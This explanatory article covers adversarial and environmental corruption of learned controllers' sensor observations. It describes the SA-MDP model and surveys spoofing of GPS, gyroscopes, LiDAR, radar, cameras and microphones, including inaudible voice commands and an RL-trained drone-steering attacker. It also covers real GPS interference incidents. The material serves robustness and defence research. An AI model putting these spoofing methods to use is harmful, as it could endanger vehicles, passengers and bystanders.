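# Sensor spoofing, environmental interference and targeted attacks on the observations of learned controllers

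## What is a state-adversarial perturbation, and what does a learned controller take for granted?

A learned controller is a program that operates a machine using a rule learned from data or trial and error, whereas older controllers follow rules written by an engineer. Researchers and companies use learned controllers in robot arms, drones and self-driving cars. All of them act on sensor reports, which can be wrong. In a state-adversarial perturbation, the controller receives a false description of its situation, chosen from a limited set to do the most damage. The perturbation doesn't change the situation itself. The term comes from research on reinforcement learning, where it is part of a mathematical model that covers accidents as well as attacks.

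### States, observations and policies

The state is the true condition of the robot and its surroundings. *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a textbook by Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), defines it as the smallest set of variables that, together with the control inputs from now on, determines the system's future regardless of its past. Which variables are needed depends on the task. Position, orientation and velocity may be enough for a car navigating a city, but the state of a racing car must also describe its tyres and suspension. The observation is what the sensors report to the controller. Even a sensor that works perfectly may not report the whole state. For example, a satellite-navigation receiver may give the position but not the heading.

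A policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. Textbooks write it π(a|s), the probability of taking action a when the state is s. But in a real machine the policy receives an observation, so writing s is harmless only while the observation matches the state.

The reward is a number that scores each step. The return is the sum of rewards over time, with later rewards weighted less: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. If the next state depends only on the present state and action, the setup is a Markov decision process (MDP), which most methods for learning a policy assume.

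A wheeled robot in a corridor has to stop at a door ten metres from where it starts. It moves one metre per step, and a sensor reports its position. Its policy is to move forward if the reading is below ten metres and otherwise to stand still. It earns a reward of 1 for every step it spends standing at the door, and nothing anywhere else. With a discount factor of 0.9, the expected return for a robot already at the door is 10 (the sum 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …). For a robot two metres short of the door, it is 8.1, because the robot needs two steps to get there.

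Now suppose that the sensor reads two metres short. At a true position of eight metres the reading is six, and the robot moves forward, which is still the right action. At ten metres the reading is eight, and the robot moves forward again, which is now wrong. This takes it to eleven metres, not nine, because it moves from its true position rather than from the reading. It continues until the reading is ten, when it is actually at twelve metres, and it stays there, two metres past the door, with a return of zero. The policy acted on each reading exactly as it had learned to. The false readings affected the robot's true position only by changing its actions.

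### Three ways of learning a policy

In reinforcement learning, the controller tries an action, receives the next observation and a reward, and adjusts its policy towards whatever earns a higher return, without being told the correct action. The corridor robot would start by rolling back and forth more or less at random, occasionally reach the door, and gradually favour the actions that led there.

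Behaviour cloning does not use the reward. Someone drives the robot to the door with a joystick while a log records the observation and the action at every step, and an ordinary fitting procedure then trains a policy to copy the expert's action for each recorded observation. The method is simple and widely used. Its best-known weakness is covariate shift, a term used by Gammelli and colleagues and many others. Small mistakes take the robot to places the expert never visited, where the policy has no examples and so makes larger mistakes.

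Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from the same kind of recording and looks for the reward that the expert was pursuing. The textbook's example is a driver who crosses a city as fast as possible. Cloning copies the right turn at a particular junction, while IRL may learn a preference for roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, which also gives guidance at junctions the driver never reached. A common version writes the reward as a weighted sum of features, R(s,a) = w·φ(s,a), and searches for weights w that make the expert do at least as well as any other policy. Too many weights pass this test. Setting w to zero, for example, makes every behaviour equally good and so fits any expert. Each IRL method therefore needs another criterion for choosing among rewards. It can then train a policy on the chosen reward.

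*Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (Kawaharazuka, Oh and colleagues, 2025) defines a vision-language-action (VLA) model as a system that takes camera images and an instruction in ordinary language and directly generates control commands for a robot. RT-2, OpenVLA and π0 are well-known examples. Developers typically train a VLA model on large collections of robot demonstrations to predict the recorded actions from the images and the instruction (*LA4VLA*, 2026), so the training is largely behaviour cloning at scale.

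### The state-adversarial model

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) introduced the standard formal description of the corridor failure, the state-adversarial Markov decision process (SA-MDP). An ordinary MDP consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a reward function R, transition probabilities p and a discount factor γ. The SA-MDP adds perturbation sets B, giving the tuple (S, A, B, R, p, γ). For each true state s, B(s) contains the states that an adversary may show to the controller in place of s. The adversary is a function ν (nu) that maps each state s to a state in B(s).

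At each step, the robot is in state s, but the adversary shows the controller ν(s), so the controller draws its action from π(a|ν(s)). The next state, drawn from p(s'|s,a), and the reward, R(s,a,s'), still depend on the true state s. In the corridor, ν(s) is s − 2, and B(s) might be every reading within two metres of s.

A state-adversarial perturbation changes only the policy's input, which becomes ν(s) instead of s. It leaves the underlying states, the rewards and the actions that the robot executes untouched, as *On the Perturbed States for Transformed Input-robust Reinforcement Learning* (Luu, Kang and colleagues, 2024) explains. A wet floor that makes the wheels slip is not a perturbation in this sense, because it alters p, the way the world responds. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) surveys attacks on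 both a controller's observations and its surroundings.

Without a perturbation set, the problem becomes trivial because the adversary can show anything. It could report ten metres at every step, the robot would never leave its starting point, and no policy relying on that sensor alone could do better than guess. Zhang and colleagues therefore usually restrict the set, B(s), to states near s, such as those a bounded measurement error would allow, so that the observation still carries information about the true state.

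Most later work makes this precise by letting each component of the observation be off by up to a single number ε. (The resulting region is called an L∞ ball.) *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) adopts this limit and cites six earlier papers that do the same. The choice is natural for a position sensor with a known tolerance, but much less so for a camera. When ε is small, the ball includes faint noise on every pixel but excludes a piece of tape over one corner of the lens, although tape is surely more likely in a warehouse.

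Zhang and colleagues use "adversary" to mean the worst-case error in measuring or estimating the state, as well as an attacker. Their opening example is a car that plans its route from GPS coordinates and hits a wall because the coordinates are off, with no attacker involved. One model can cover both cases because it considers the return that a policy earns against the worst choice from B(s). The expected return cannot drop below that level, whether dust or an attacker corrupted the reading, as long as the false reading stays inside B(s). This guarantee doesn't indicate how often anything so bad will happen, and it no longer holds once a reading falls outside B(s).

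The same paper distinguishes the SA-MDP from two older models, the partially observable MDP (POMDP) and the robust MDP, and proves several results about optimal policies. For that analysis, it assumes that ν is a fixed function of the current state. *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* (2026) extends the model by letting the controller act on its past observations as well as the latest one, because patterns in the sequence can reveal manipulation.

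### Where false observations come from

Sensor spoofing, which feeds a sensor a counterfeit or injected signal, is one of three sources of false observations that matter for robots and vehicles. For example, a drone that accepts imitation satellite signals will report the wrong position. *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments* (2025) uses SA-MDP training as a benchmark for drone controllers under spoofing and other attacks.

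Environmental interference can distort a sensor's readings without an attacker. A flux-gate compass is useful for navigation because it responds to magnetic north, but it also responds to iron and steel in the building. This effect is so strong that Gammelli and colleagues describe the compass as often useless in some indoor environments.

In a targeted attack, the attacker computes or learns the perturbation from the behaviour of the specific policy it is meant to mislead. Luu and colleagues give the example of a robot arm with a camera pointed at an object. An attacker adds noise that a person would not notice to the camera image, and the arm acts on the altered image even though the object has not moved.

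Any of these could make the corridor robot's sensor read two metres short, and the policy would respond in the same way each time because it receives only the number. An attacker who knows the policy can cause the same failure with a smaller error. If the attacker knows that the robot stops at a reading of ten, they can wait until it is at the door and make the sensor read 9.9. The robot then goes one step further and stands at eleven metres with the same return of zero, even though the next reading is correct. This takes a single error of ten centimetres, and a random error of the same size at any other point in the corridor would change nothing.

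So far the controller has finished learning before anything goes wrong, which is the usual setting. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes state perturbation as a "test-stage attack" on a well-trained policy, and Luu and colleagues also keep the policy's parameters frozen while the adversary operates. Corruption of the training data can look quite different. Suppose that the sensor reads two metres short while a person demonstrates the task with a joystick. The person stops the robot at the door, the log shows a stop at eight metres, and the cloned policy learns to stop when the reading is eight. If a technician then repairs the sensor, the robot stops two metres before the door. If nobody repairs it, the errors in training and operation cancel and the robot stops at the door. At least in a case this simple, the difference between the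 two errors matters more to a cloned policy than the size of either.

### What the controller takes for granted

The learning methods above all rest on assumptions so convenient that papers often leave them unstated. False observations can violate four of these assumptions.

The most basic assumption is that *the observation is the state*. Luu and colleagues explicitly distinguish the underlying state from the state the agent perceives, and say the two are identical when there is no attack. Schott and colleagues are more cautious. They start from a POMDP, where the controller never has the state itself and should in principle use its whole history of observations, but for ease of notation they then let the policy depend only on the latest observation.

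Engineers commonly assume that sensor errors are *random and small*. More exactly, Gammelli and colleagues report, they assume that random errors average out to zero and fall symmetrically around a single peak. If so, the average of a hundred independent readings has about a tenth of the typical error of one. But averaging doesn't help when every reading is two metres short, because the average is then two metres short as well. The assumption can fail without any adversary. The textbook's example is a sonar whose errors come mostly from noise in its timing circuits, which fits the assumption well enough until the sonar meets a material that produces coherent reflections. It then tends to overestimate the distance, and its errors have an asymmetric distribution with two peaks.

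Learning from data also assumes that *operation resembles training*. Covariate shift can break this assumption, and so can the reality gap, the difference between the simulator where a policy learned and the world where it has to work. Schott and colleagues count the reality gap among the main obstacles to reliable reinforcement learning. A false observation may be unlike anything in the training data, as when glare washes out a camera image, or it may look ordinary. The corridor robot has received a reading of eight metres many times, but its true position is now different from the one that used to go with that reading.

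Behaviour cloning and IRL also assume that *demonstrations record what the expert saw and did*. They treat each state-action pair in their data as a situation the expert faced and the response the expert chose. But the person with the joystick was looking at the door, while the log contains the sensor's reading. From the faulty corridor log, an IRL method could reasonably infer that the expert wanted to be at eight metres. Because the error is in the recovered reward, a different robot with a perfect sensor, trained on that reward, would also learn to stop two metres before the door.

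## How can a sensor be made to report something false?

The corridor robot's position sensor read two metres short, and the cause has not mattered so far. It matters for an attack because the attacker has to produce the error physically, and the way the sensor works limits which errors are possible. Few sensors directly measure the quantity that the controller uses. A LiDAR, which maps its surroundings with laser pulses, measures how long the light takes to return and converts that time into a distance. A satellite receiver times radio signals, and an accelerometer measures how far a tiny weight moves against its springs. Anyone who can change the delay or the movement can change the reading without touching the robot's software.

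Some attacks make the reading disappear. Others add a constant offset or a slow drift, and sensors that map the surroundings can report an object that does not exist or miss a real one. The attacker may be able to choose the false value almost freely or only disturb the reading. In the state-adversarial model, these differences determine which false states belong in B(s), and that set is often very different from a small ball around the true state.

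In *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"), Xu, Han and colleagues (2022) reviewed 71 papers on the spoofing of self-driving cars, drones and automated guided vehicles, such as driverless warehouse carts. They define spoofing broadly enough to include stickers on road signs and specially shaped objects beside the road. In those cases the sensor correctly reports what is there, but a detection program misinterprets the data. A counterfeit echo or satellite signal makes the sensor's own report false.

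### Satellite positioning

GPS and the other global navigation satellite systems (GNSS) broadcast radio signals that carry the time of transmission and the satellite's position. A receiver calculates its own position from how long the signals took to arrive. Leaving aside smaller errors, the distance it measures to satellite i is

ρᵢ = |x − pᵢ| + cb,

where x is the receiver's position, pᵢ the satellite's, c the speed of light and b the error of the receiver's clock. The position has three components and the clock error is a fourth unknown, so the receiver needs at least four satellites. Radio waves travel 300 metres in a millionth of a second, which means that a very small change in timing can move the calculated position a long way.

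The signals travel over 20,000 kilometres and are so faint on arrival that a transmitter on the ground can easily overpower them, as Hunt explains in *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits* (2026). Xu and colleagues point out that the GPS signals civilian vehicles use also lack authentication, so a receiver cannot check who sent them. In a spoofing attack, the receiver locks onto a stronger counterfeit and calculates whatever position the counterfeit timing implies. Unequal delays change the position x, but a delay shared by every signal ends up in b and makes only the clock wrong.

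The attacker can make the false position jump to another place, keep a constant offset or drift slowly away from the true one. Xu and colleagues review early demonstrations in which attackers brought drones down by making them register a position inside a no-fly zone, or sent them to the wrong place when they were meant to return home. A subtler attack shifted a car's reported position a little at a time, so that the false route matched the shape of real roads and the navigation system directed the car to the wrong destination. Another used a sideways offset to steer a self-driving car off the road or into the opposite lane. The review covers only vehicles with separate modules for perception, planning and control, so none of these attacks targeted a single learned policy that maps sensor readings to actions.

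Jamming is a cruder attack that hides the satellite signals under strong radio noise, so the receiver can no longer work out its position. The attacker decides when the reading disappears but has little control over what replaces it. Some controllers then receive no reading, and others receive an estimate from the inertial sensors, which drifts until the signal returns. In the strict SA-MDP, the adversary must always show the controller some state, so modelling a missing reading requires either an extra symbol to represent it or a rule for filling the gap.

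### Interference with aircraft and ships

Satellite interference has become routine in several parts of the world. The International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, counted 67% more reports of jamming and 193% more of spoofing than in 2023, according to AviationPros' *IATA Safety Report Highlights Airport Infrastructure And Ground Handling Risks*, an account of the association's 2025 safety report. Benoit Figuet, a researcher at the Zurich University of Applied Sciences, runs a tracking service that shows about 900 affected flights a day, Hunt reports. The Baltic Sea region is among the worst places. Its governments told the International Civil Aviation Organization that interference had affected nearly 123,000 flights in the first four months of 2025, and in April it affected 27.4% of flights, according to TRT World's *Russian GPS jamming disrupted 123,000 flights over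 Baltic airspace*. Investigators traced the source to Russia.

Most of these flights presumably landed without trouble, but a false position affects more than navigation. Aircraft carry a warning system that compares their position with the terrain, and a false position can trigger an alarm to pull up when the plane is at a safe altitude. Hunt describes pilots switching off the warnings and manually disconnecting their clocks from GPS, because a counterfeit signal also affects other equipment that relies on GPS, including the weather radar. The president of the international pilots' federation told her he fears pilots will stop trusting the alarms. A designer who feeds the same satellite position into several inputs of a learned policy creates a similar problem, since the inputs may agree with one another and all be wrong.

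The numbers are even larger at sea, where about 970 ships a day experienced interference around the Strait of Hormuz after 13 June 2025, according to figures from a maritime information centre reported in Schuler's *GPS Jamming in Strait of Hormuz Raises Maritime Safety Concerns* (2025). The National's *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming* (2026) gives the same number for June 2026, citing an expert witness at a British parliamentary hearing. One of the two dates is probably a mistake, and the earlier one is safer because Schuler's article appeared in June 2025.

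Interference with ships' navigation reached a new peak in the war that began with American and Israeli strikes on Iran on 28 February 2026. On the first day, it disrupted more than 1,100 commercial ships, according to figures from the shipping intelligence firm Windward that Hunt cites in *Ships and planes are vulnerable to GPS jamming* (2026). Some ships appeared to be at airports or at a nuclear power plant. By 3 March another firm, Lloyd's List Intelligence, had logged 1,735 events, typically lasting three to four hours each, that affected 655 vessels. The Insider's *At least 1,000 civilian ships in the Persian Gulf* describes an assessment by the Joint Maritime Information Center, which reports on threats to merchant ships. According to the assessment, the interference shifted ships' reported positions and intermittently degraded the signal. Spoofing also occurs outside the Gulf. A Georgia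 Tech study of 367,000 ships found 22 hot spots, according to RNTF's *367,000-Ship Study, 22 GPS Spoofing Hot Spots* (2026), a post by a foundation that campaigns for backups to GPS.

These totals cannot be added together because one counts flights, another ships and a third separate events, but they show that false positions are common outside the laboratory. These cases also show that an attack can be hard to distinguish from environmental interference. The armed forces in the Gulf are mostly trying to divert drones and missiles, but their counterfeit signals also reach passing tankers that nobody is targeting.

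Accidents are much rarer, and it is hard to say how much interference contributed to them. On 14 May 2026, a medical plane approaching an airport in New Mexico before dawn hit a mountainside, killing all four people on board. American investigators found that the military had been jamming GPS in the area, and the Federal Aviation Administration had warned pilots in advance, according to WTOP News' *Military jamming disrupted a medical plane’s GPS system before it crashed* (2026). When the pilots reported problems, the air traffic controller gave them headings and persuaded the military to stop jamming. The pilots then said they could see the airport and would land visually, so the controller let the jamming resume, and the plane crashed shortly afterwards. The preliminary report doesn't give a cause. John Cox, a retired airline pilot, argued that losing GPS should not by itself cause a crash.

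In the Red Sea in May 2025, the container ship MSC Antonia appeared to jump hundreds of miles south on its crew's display. The crew became disoriented and the ship ran aground, according to a maritime systems researcher in Down To Earth's *When GPS lies at sea*. Salvage took more than five weeks. In June, the tankers Front Eagle and Adalynn collided in an area of heavy jamming. Two days earlier, tracking data had placed Front Eagle on land in Iran, but Schuler reports that the collision was being attributed to navigational error rather than malicious activity.

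People were in command in all three accidents, and none of the accounts mentions a learned controller, so the accidents are evidence about how often navigation fails and how an experienced crew copes. The medical plane's pilots knew their GPS was unreliable and could ask someone for a heading, but a learned policy has such an alternative only if its designers provided one.

### Inertial sensors

Inertial sensors measure the robot's own motion. An accelerometer in a modern drone contains a microscopic weight on springs, and acceleration shifts the weight, which changes an electrical capacitance. A gyroscope of the same type keeps its weight vibrating and detects the sideways movement that turning causes. Like anything on springs, these weights have a natural frequency, and sound close to it makes them resonate, so the sensor reports movement that isn't happening. Because the electronics sample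 the signal at fixed intervals, a fast vibration can also show up as a slow one or as a steady offset, much as a wheel in a film can seem to turn backwards.

The controller may therefore receive violent noise, an oscillation or a constant offset. Researchers have crashed drones this way, and later work achieved some control over the false value, first in accelerometers and then in gyroscopes, according to Xu and colleagues. That control was limited, and Han and Kim's *Blind Spot in Sensor Fusion* describes earlier attacks as causing either complete loss of stability or a coarse drift in some direction, because the attackers had no feedback for correcting the drone's path.

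Even a small false reading can have a large effect if it lasts. Suppose the gyroscope of a hovering drone reports a constant false rotation of β radians per second. The autopilot cancels the apparent rotation by rotating the drone the other way, so after t seconds the drone is tilted by about βt. A tilted drone accelerates sideways at roughly gβt, where g is the acceleration due to gravity, and its displacement is about gβt³/6. These approximations hold only while the tilt is small and nothing corrects the error. A constant false acceleration a displaces the drone by about at²/2, which grows more slowly.

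Han and Kim found that the correction also takes much longer for the gyroscope. They simulated a drone hovering at 60 metres with the widely used open-source PX4 autopilot and ran 50 trials for each sensor. They chose false readings for the two sensors that would have the same physical effect over the first second. The autopilot began to register the accelerometer error after 0.14 seconds, and the drone strayed at most 2.2 metres. The gyroscope error took 2.5 seconds to register, and the drone was on average 404.5 metres away before it began to return. Satellite velocity readings provide a direct check on acceleration, but no other sensor on the drone measures rotation rate, so the autopilot has to infer the gyroscope error from the drone's gradual displacement.

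Han and Kim then used reinforcement learning to train an attacker that adjusts the false rotation as it watches the drone move. It brought drones into a target region ten metres in radius in 85.1% of attempts, and the method also worked on real aircraft. The attacker is the learned controller in this experiment, while the autopilots it targets, PX4 and ArduPilot, follow rules that engineers wrote. The study assumes that the attacker can add any chosen offset to the gyroscope and observe the drone from outside, and the researchers describe their success rate as an upper bound rather than a complete physical demonstration. The results show what an attacker could do with precise control over a gyroscope, but not whether sound or light can provide that control in flight.

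### LiDAR, radar and ultrasound

These sensors send out a pulse and time its echo. For LiDAR the distance is d = cΔt/2, where Δt is the delay, halved because the pulse travels there and back. An extra delay of ten nanoseconds adds 1.5 metres. The sensor measures in many directions and combines the results into a point cloud, a three-dimensional set of points on nearby surfaces. A simple detector cannot distinguish its own reflected pulse from an imitation that arrives during the period when it accepts echoes. The timing of the imitation sets the apparent distance, so an attacker can place each false point fairly precisely.

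One false point is rarely enough, however, because a neural network usually processes the point cloud before the vehicle makes a decision. The network detects clusters of points shaped like cars or pedestrians, so a false obstacle must resemble one of these. Xu and colleagues describe attacks that created a wall or a vehicle in front of a car. A car that brakes hard for a false obstacle can be hit from behind, and one stopped at a junction may stay there through a green light. Other attacks made a real obstacle disappear from the network's output, which is more dangerous because the car may drive into it. Some of these attacks need no counterfeit light, because an object with an unusual shape, or ordinary objects in certain positions, can produce genuine echoes that cause the network to miss the obstacle.

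Radar uses radio waves, which makes it more dependable in bad weather, and it can estimate an object's speed as well as its distance. A fake echo can make radar detect a vehicle that isn't there or place a real one in the wrong position. In demonstrations covered by the review, such echoes made cars stop, brake hard or change lane. One longer attack used the car's cruise control to cause a high-speed crash. Xu and colleagues found no work that hid an obstacle from a vehicle's radar, although they consider it feasible with material that absorbs radio waves.

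Ultrasonic parking sensors measure distance by timing the echo of a sound pulse, which takes about three milliseconds to travel a metre. A false echo makes an obstacle appear closer than it is, or makes one appear where there is none, so the car brakes. The attacker can fake only a single distance, not an object's shape, because the sensor reports little else.

### Cameras

A camera pixel accumulates electrical charge while light falls on it. Under very strong light it reaches its maximum, and any detail in that part of the picture is lost. The attacker can control only roughly which area is affected. Projected light gives finer control. Xu and colleagues describe attackers who created false obstacles and misleading lane markings by projecting images onto a road or wall, or by shining light into the lens. Some used infrared light, which many cameras detect but people cannot see. In all these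 cases the projected shape has to affect a particular detection program, so the attack depends on how that program was trained as well as on the optics.

Many cameras have a rolling shutter, which exposes the rows of the image one after another. If a light flickers faster than the camera reads the whole image, some rows record it while it is bright and others while it is dark. This produces stripes in the image that a person would not see. An attacker can influence the width, brightness and colour of the stripes but cannot draw an arbitrary picture, because every pixel in a row is exposed at the same time. Stripes across a traffic light or sign may change how a network classifies it.

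Interference can also corrupt an image after the light has become an electrical signal. The image data travels from the sensor chip to the computer over a cable or circuit, where a strong electromagnetic field can induce voltages that corrupt part of it. Lines can shift, colours can change or a whole frame can fail to arrive. The attacker typically has less control over the content than with projected light, since the effect depends on the cable, the data format and the timing of the disturbance.

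Some cameras use readings from an inertial sensor to compensate for shaking. Sound can make that sensor register a false movement. The camera then compensates for a movement that never happened and blurs an image that would have been sharp. In one study in the review, the blur from this false stabilisation caused a detection network to miss objects, misclassify them or report objects that did not exist. The attacker controls the motion of the blur, but which error follows depends on how the network responds.

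A drone can use a camera pointed at the ground to measure how fast it is drifting, because the ground appears to move as the drone drifts. Researchers moved a pattern of projected light across the ground below a hovering drone, and the drone followed the pattern to compensate for a drift that didn't exist. The attackers could choose the direction of this false velocity.

### Microphones

A microphone on a vehicle or robot that accepts spoken commands can report a voice that was never audible in the room. Its amplifier is not perfectly linear, so for an input x the output is roughly x + kx², where k is small. If x contains two tones with frequencies f₁ and f₂, the squared term adds a tone at the difference, f₁ − f₂. Both original tones can be too high for people to hear while their difference falls within the range of speech.

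Attackers can also hide a command in music or background noise, so that people hear the sound but don't recognise the words. Either way, the attacker has nearly complete control over the wording of the command. Xu and colleagues describe an attack that used inaudible speech to reach the navigation and entertainment functions of an Audi. A false command of this kind can give the vehicle a new destination, though it does not change the vehicle's estimate of where obstacles are. For a VLA robot that takes spoken instructions, the instruction is one of the two main inputs, alongside camera images.

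### From a false reading to a wrong action

Xu and colleagues argue that errors from different sensors pass through a vehicle along a small number of paths. In their model, the vehicle uses sensor data to estimate its own position and motion and the objects around it. They call these estimates states, although they can differ from the vehicle's true condition. A planner uses the estimates to choose a long-term route and the next manoeuvre, and a control stage turns these choices into commands for the motors.

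A false reading can bypass planning, as when a wrong rotation rate destabilises a drone. It can also change the next decision, as with an invented obstacle, or the long-term plan, as with a false destination. By combining these possibilities, the researchers identify five attack paths that go through the loop once, and they add two that go through it twice. In one of these two, a false inertial reading causes a blurred image, which leads to the wrong action. In the other, a false position makes a car look for its traffic light in the wrong part of a correct image, so it runs a red light.

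To look for gaps in the literature, Xu and colleagues divided a vehicle's software into 12 functions and traced 44 flows from a sensor to a final control function. Combining these flows with known ways of spoofing each sensor gave 103 possible attacks, of which earlier papers had carried out 26. Many of the remaining 77 concern localisation, the process by which a vehicle works out where it is. Researchers had usually attacked localisation through GPS, but vehicles can also locate themselves with LiDAR or cameras, especially indoors. Other untried attacks would make a car give a nearby object too low a priority and fail to slow down. Only three papers covered attacks that go round the loop twice.

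The number 77 is less alarming than it sounds because it counts combinations of a sensor, a technique and a function for which the researchers found no published work, and they would have counted more if they had divided the software more finely. They thought most of the combinations would be easy to achieve with existing techniques, which may be right, but they tested only two ideas.

In the first test, the researchers took LiDAR scans from KITTI, a standard collection of driving data, and inserted a small drone near the car in front. A search procedure adjusted the drone's position until PointRCNN, a neural network that detects objects in point clouds, placed the car too far to the left. A following vehicle might then accelerate into what looks like a free lane. The second test concerned loop closure, in which a vehicle detects that it has returned to a place it has already mapped. The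 researchers added similar patches and objects to a junction and a straight road in a simulated city. The mapping program ORB-SLAM2 matched 34 visual features between the two places, treated them as the same place and moved the vehicle's estimated position to the wrong one.

Both tests show that the software can fail in this way, but not how often it would, since the paper presents individual examples without success rates and no vehicle was driven. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that physical experiments would be more convincing. PointRCNN is a learned program, but it only detects objects. The review excludes systems in which one learned model turns sensor data directly into commands, on the grounds that they were mostly academic and not ready for commercial use. That was reasonable in 2022, but it leaves out VLA models.

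### From the laboratory to the road

The hundreds of ships in the Gulf that showed false positions demonstrate that satellite navigation can be spoofed in the field. A counterfeit radio signal spreads over a wide area and affects any receiver that picks it up strongly enough, so the transmitter does not need to follow a particular ship. Han and Kim call GPS spoofing of drones trivially detectable by modern autopilots, but a ship's older equipment may not make the same checks, and detecting a false position does not supply the true one.

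With the other sensors, the physical signal must reach a small target with enough strength and, in some cases, at the right moment. The distances reported in the review by Xu and colleagues vary widely.

| Sensor under attack | Reported distance | What has to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| LiDAR | Up to about 100 m | Laser light at the right moment |
| Satellite receiver | 40 m in one car experiment | A radio signal stronger than the satellites' |
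| Inertial sensor | About 38 m | Loud sound near the natural frequency |
| Radar | 26 m | A radio wave resembling an echo |
| Microphone | About 20 m | Ultrasound that carries speech |
| Ultrasonic sensor | 2 m | An imitation sound pulse |

The LiDAR figure may overstate the distance at which an attack works, because it is based on the range over which a LiDAR can measure rather than on a successful attack on a car a hundred metres away. The satellite figure is too low, since it comes from one experiment with a small transmitter, and the ships in the Gulf were affected over a far larger area. The distance for microphones has grown from 1.75 metres to nearly 20 over several years of research, so the other figures may be out of date too.

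A moving vehicle is harder to aim at. To follow a car passing at 50 km/h, an attacker 20 metres from the road must turn the beam by about 40 degrees a second at the closest point, and keep it on a LiDAR opening that may be only a few centimetres wide. A broad beam is easier to keep on target but delivers less light, and vibration or a passing lorry can interrupt it. Sound is also hard to deliver from a distance, because its pressure roughly halves each time the distance doubles, and wind and motor noise interfere. A brief interruption matters little if the attacker only wants the car to brake once, but much more if an obstacle has to stay hidden until the car reaches it.

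Newer hardware removes some weaknesses. A camera that exposes every row at once does not produce rolling-shutter stripes. A LiDAR that varies the timing of its pulses, or gives them a recognisable pattern, can reject many imitation echoes, and Xu and colleagues list such randomisation among the defences. An attacker who cannot predict the timing will have trouble faking a convincing car, because the false points scatter. Success against an older LiDAR is therefore weak evidence that an attacker can make a newer one detect an object that isn't there. Randomisation may do less against an attacker who only wants to hide a real object, since scattered false points can also bury its echoes.

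## How do weather, light and wear corrupt observations when nobody is attacking?

Fog adds false points near a LiDAR and hides real ones farther away. Each droplet reflects a little of the laser light straight back (backscatter), so the sensor reports scattered points in empty air, much as it would after a failed attempt to fake an obstacle. Fog also weakens the echoes from real objects, because the light must pass through it twice. If fog removes a fraction α of the beam per metre, the share that survives the round trip to an object at distance d is e^(−2αd). When a person can see about 100 metres, α is roughly 0.03, and the echo from a car 50 metres away has only 5% of its clear-weather strength. Rain usually has a milder effect. Dust can be worse, especially when the robot's own wheels raise it, because a dense cloud looks like a solid object.

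### What goes wrong in the other sensors

A camera in the dark collects too little light. The number of photons that reach a pixel varies randomly by about its square root, so a pixel that collects 10,000 photons has an error of 1%, while one that collects 100 has an error of 10%. A longer exposure gathers more light but blurs anything that moves. A car at 36 km/h travels 33 centimetres in a thirtieth of a second. Low sun saturates part of the image, and light scattering inside the lens reduces the contrast elsewhere. Dirt on the lens scatters even more light, so a dirty camera that works well enough under cloud may be nearly useless when it faces the sun.

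Depth cameras, which measure the distance to each point in an image, have trouble with shiny and transparent surfaces. Many of them project an infrared pattern and work out distances from how it appears to the camera. Polished metal can reflect the pattern away, which leaves a hole in the data, or act as a mirror and make a surface appear behind the metal. Glass lets most of the pattern through, so a robot arm may receive an accurate distance to a table but none to the drinking glass on it, and a mobile robot may mistake a glass door for open space.

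Buildings cause errors in satellite positioning. In a narrow street, one building can block the direct signal from a satellite while another reflects it to the receiver. The receiver calculates its position as if the signal had travelled in a straight line, so a reflection that adds 30 metres to the path makes the measured distance to that satellite 30 metres too long and shifts the calculated position. The error for a parked car will stay similar for minutes because the satellites' directions change slowly.

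A modest stray magnetic field can make a compass point the wrong way. If the horizontal part of the Earth's field is 20 microtesla and a steel cabinet adds 5 microtesla at right angles, the compass turns by about 14 degrees, and a robot that follows it for ten metres ends up 2.4 metres to one side. Electric motors also produce magnetic fields, so a drone's heading error can grow as it increases thrust.

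Heat and age change sensors gradually. As a gyroscope warms up, it may begin to report a slight rotation while the robot is standing still. An uncorrected error of 0.01 degrees per second adds up to 36 degrees in an hour. A robot that measures distance by counting wheel turns will overestimate it as its tyres wear down, because smaller wheels turn more often per metre. If the diameter shrinks by 1%, the error is about ten metres per kilometre.

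Even a perfect image can mislead the controller if it arrives late. At ten metres per second, a car travels a metre during a delay of a tenth of a second, so it is already a metre past the position the image shows. Some systems repeat the last image when the next one fails to arrive, and the controller then receives input in which nothing moves.

### Errors that persist and coincide

Few of these errors fit the common assumption that errors are random and average out to zero. The error beside a steel cabinet recurs whenever the robot returns, reflected satellite signals make measured distances too long, and mud on a lens covers the same pixels in every frame until someone cleans it.

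Errors that persist are much harder to average out. If n readings each have a typical error σ, and any two of the errors have correlation ρ, the average has a typical error of

σ√((1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n).

If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging a hundred readings reduces the error from σ to only 0.71σ, compared with 0.1σ for independent errors, and further readings barely help.

Correlation between sensor failures matters at least as much. Suppose a camera and a LiDAR each fail to detect a car ahead in one out of every thousand moments. If the failures are independent, both sensors miss the car in one moment out of a million. But if the same fog causes all the failures, both miss it at the same time, in one moment out of a thousand. This is an argument for combining sensors that fail in different conditions.

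A policy's actions also affect which sensor errors it encounters. A delivery robot that drives west in the evening faces low sun, which it could avoid by taking a parallel street through a tunnel. A reward that counts only travel time doesn't penalize driving into the glare. Similarly, a robot that accelerates on a dirt track can raise dust that hides the track. Error statistics collected with a cautious policy may therefore be a poor guide to the errors a faster one will encounter, even with identical sensors on the same route. Simulations leave out this feedback if they add noise without regard to the robot's location or recent actions.

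### Tesla's cars in glare, fog and dust

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator, is investigating how Tesla's camera-based Full Self-Driving (FSD) software, which the driver must supervise, copes with these conditions. It opened a preliminary evaluation on 17 October 2024 after four crashes in which FSD was on and the car had entered an area of poor visibility. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists sun glare, fog and airborne dust among the causes of the poor visibility. One car killed a pedestrian, and another crash involved a reported injury. CBS News reported that the death occurred in Rimrock, Arizona, in November 2023.

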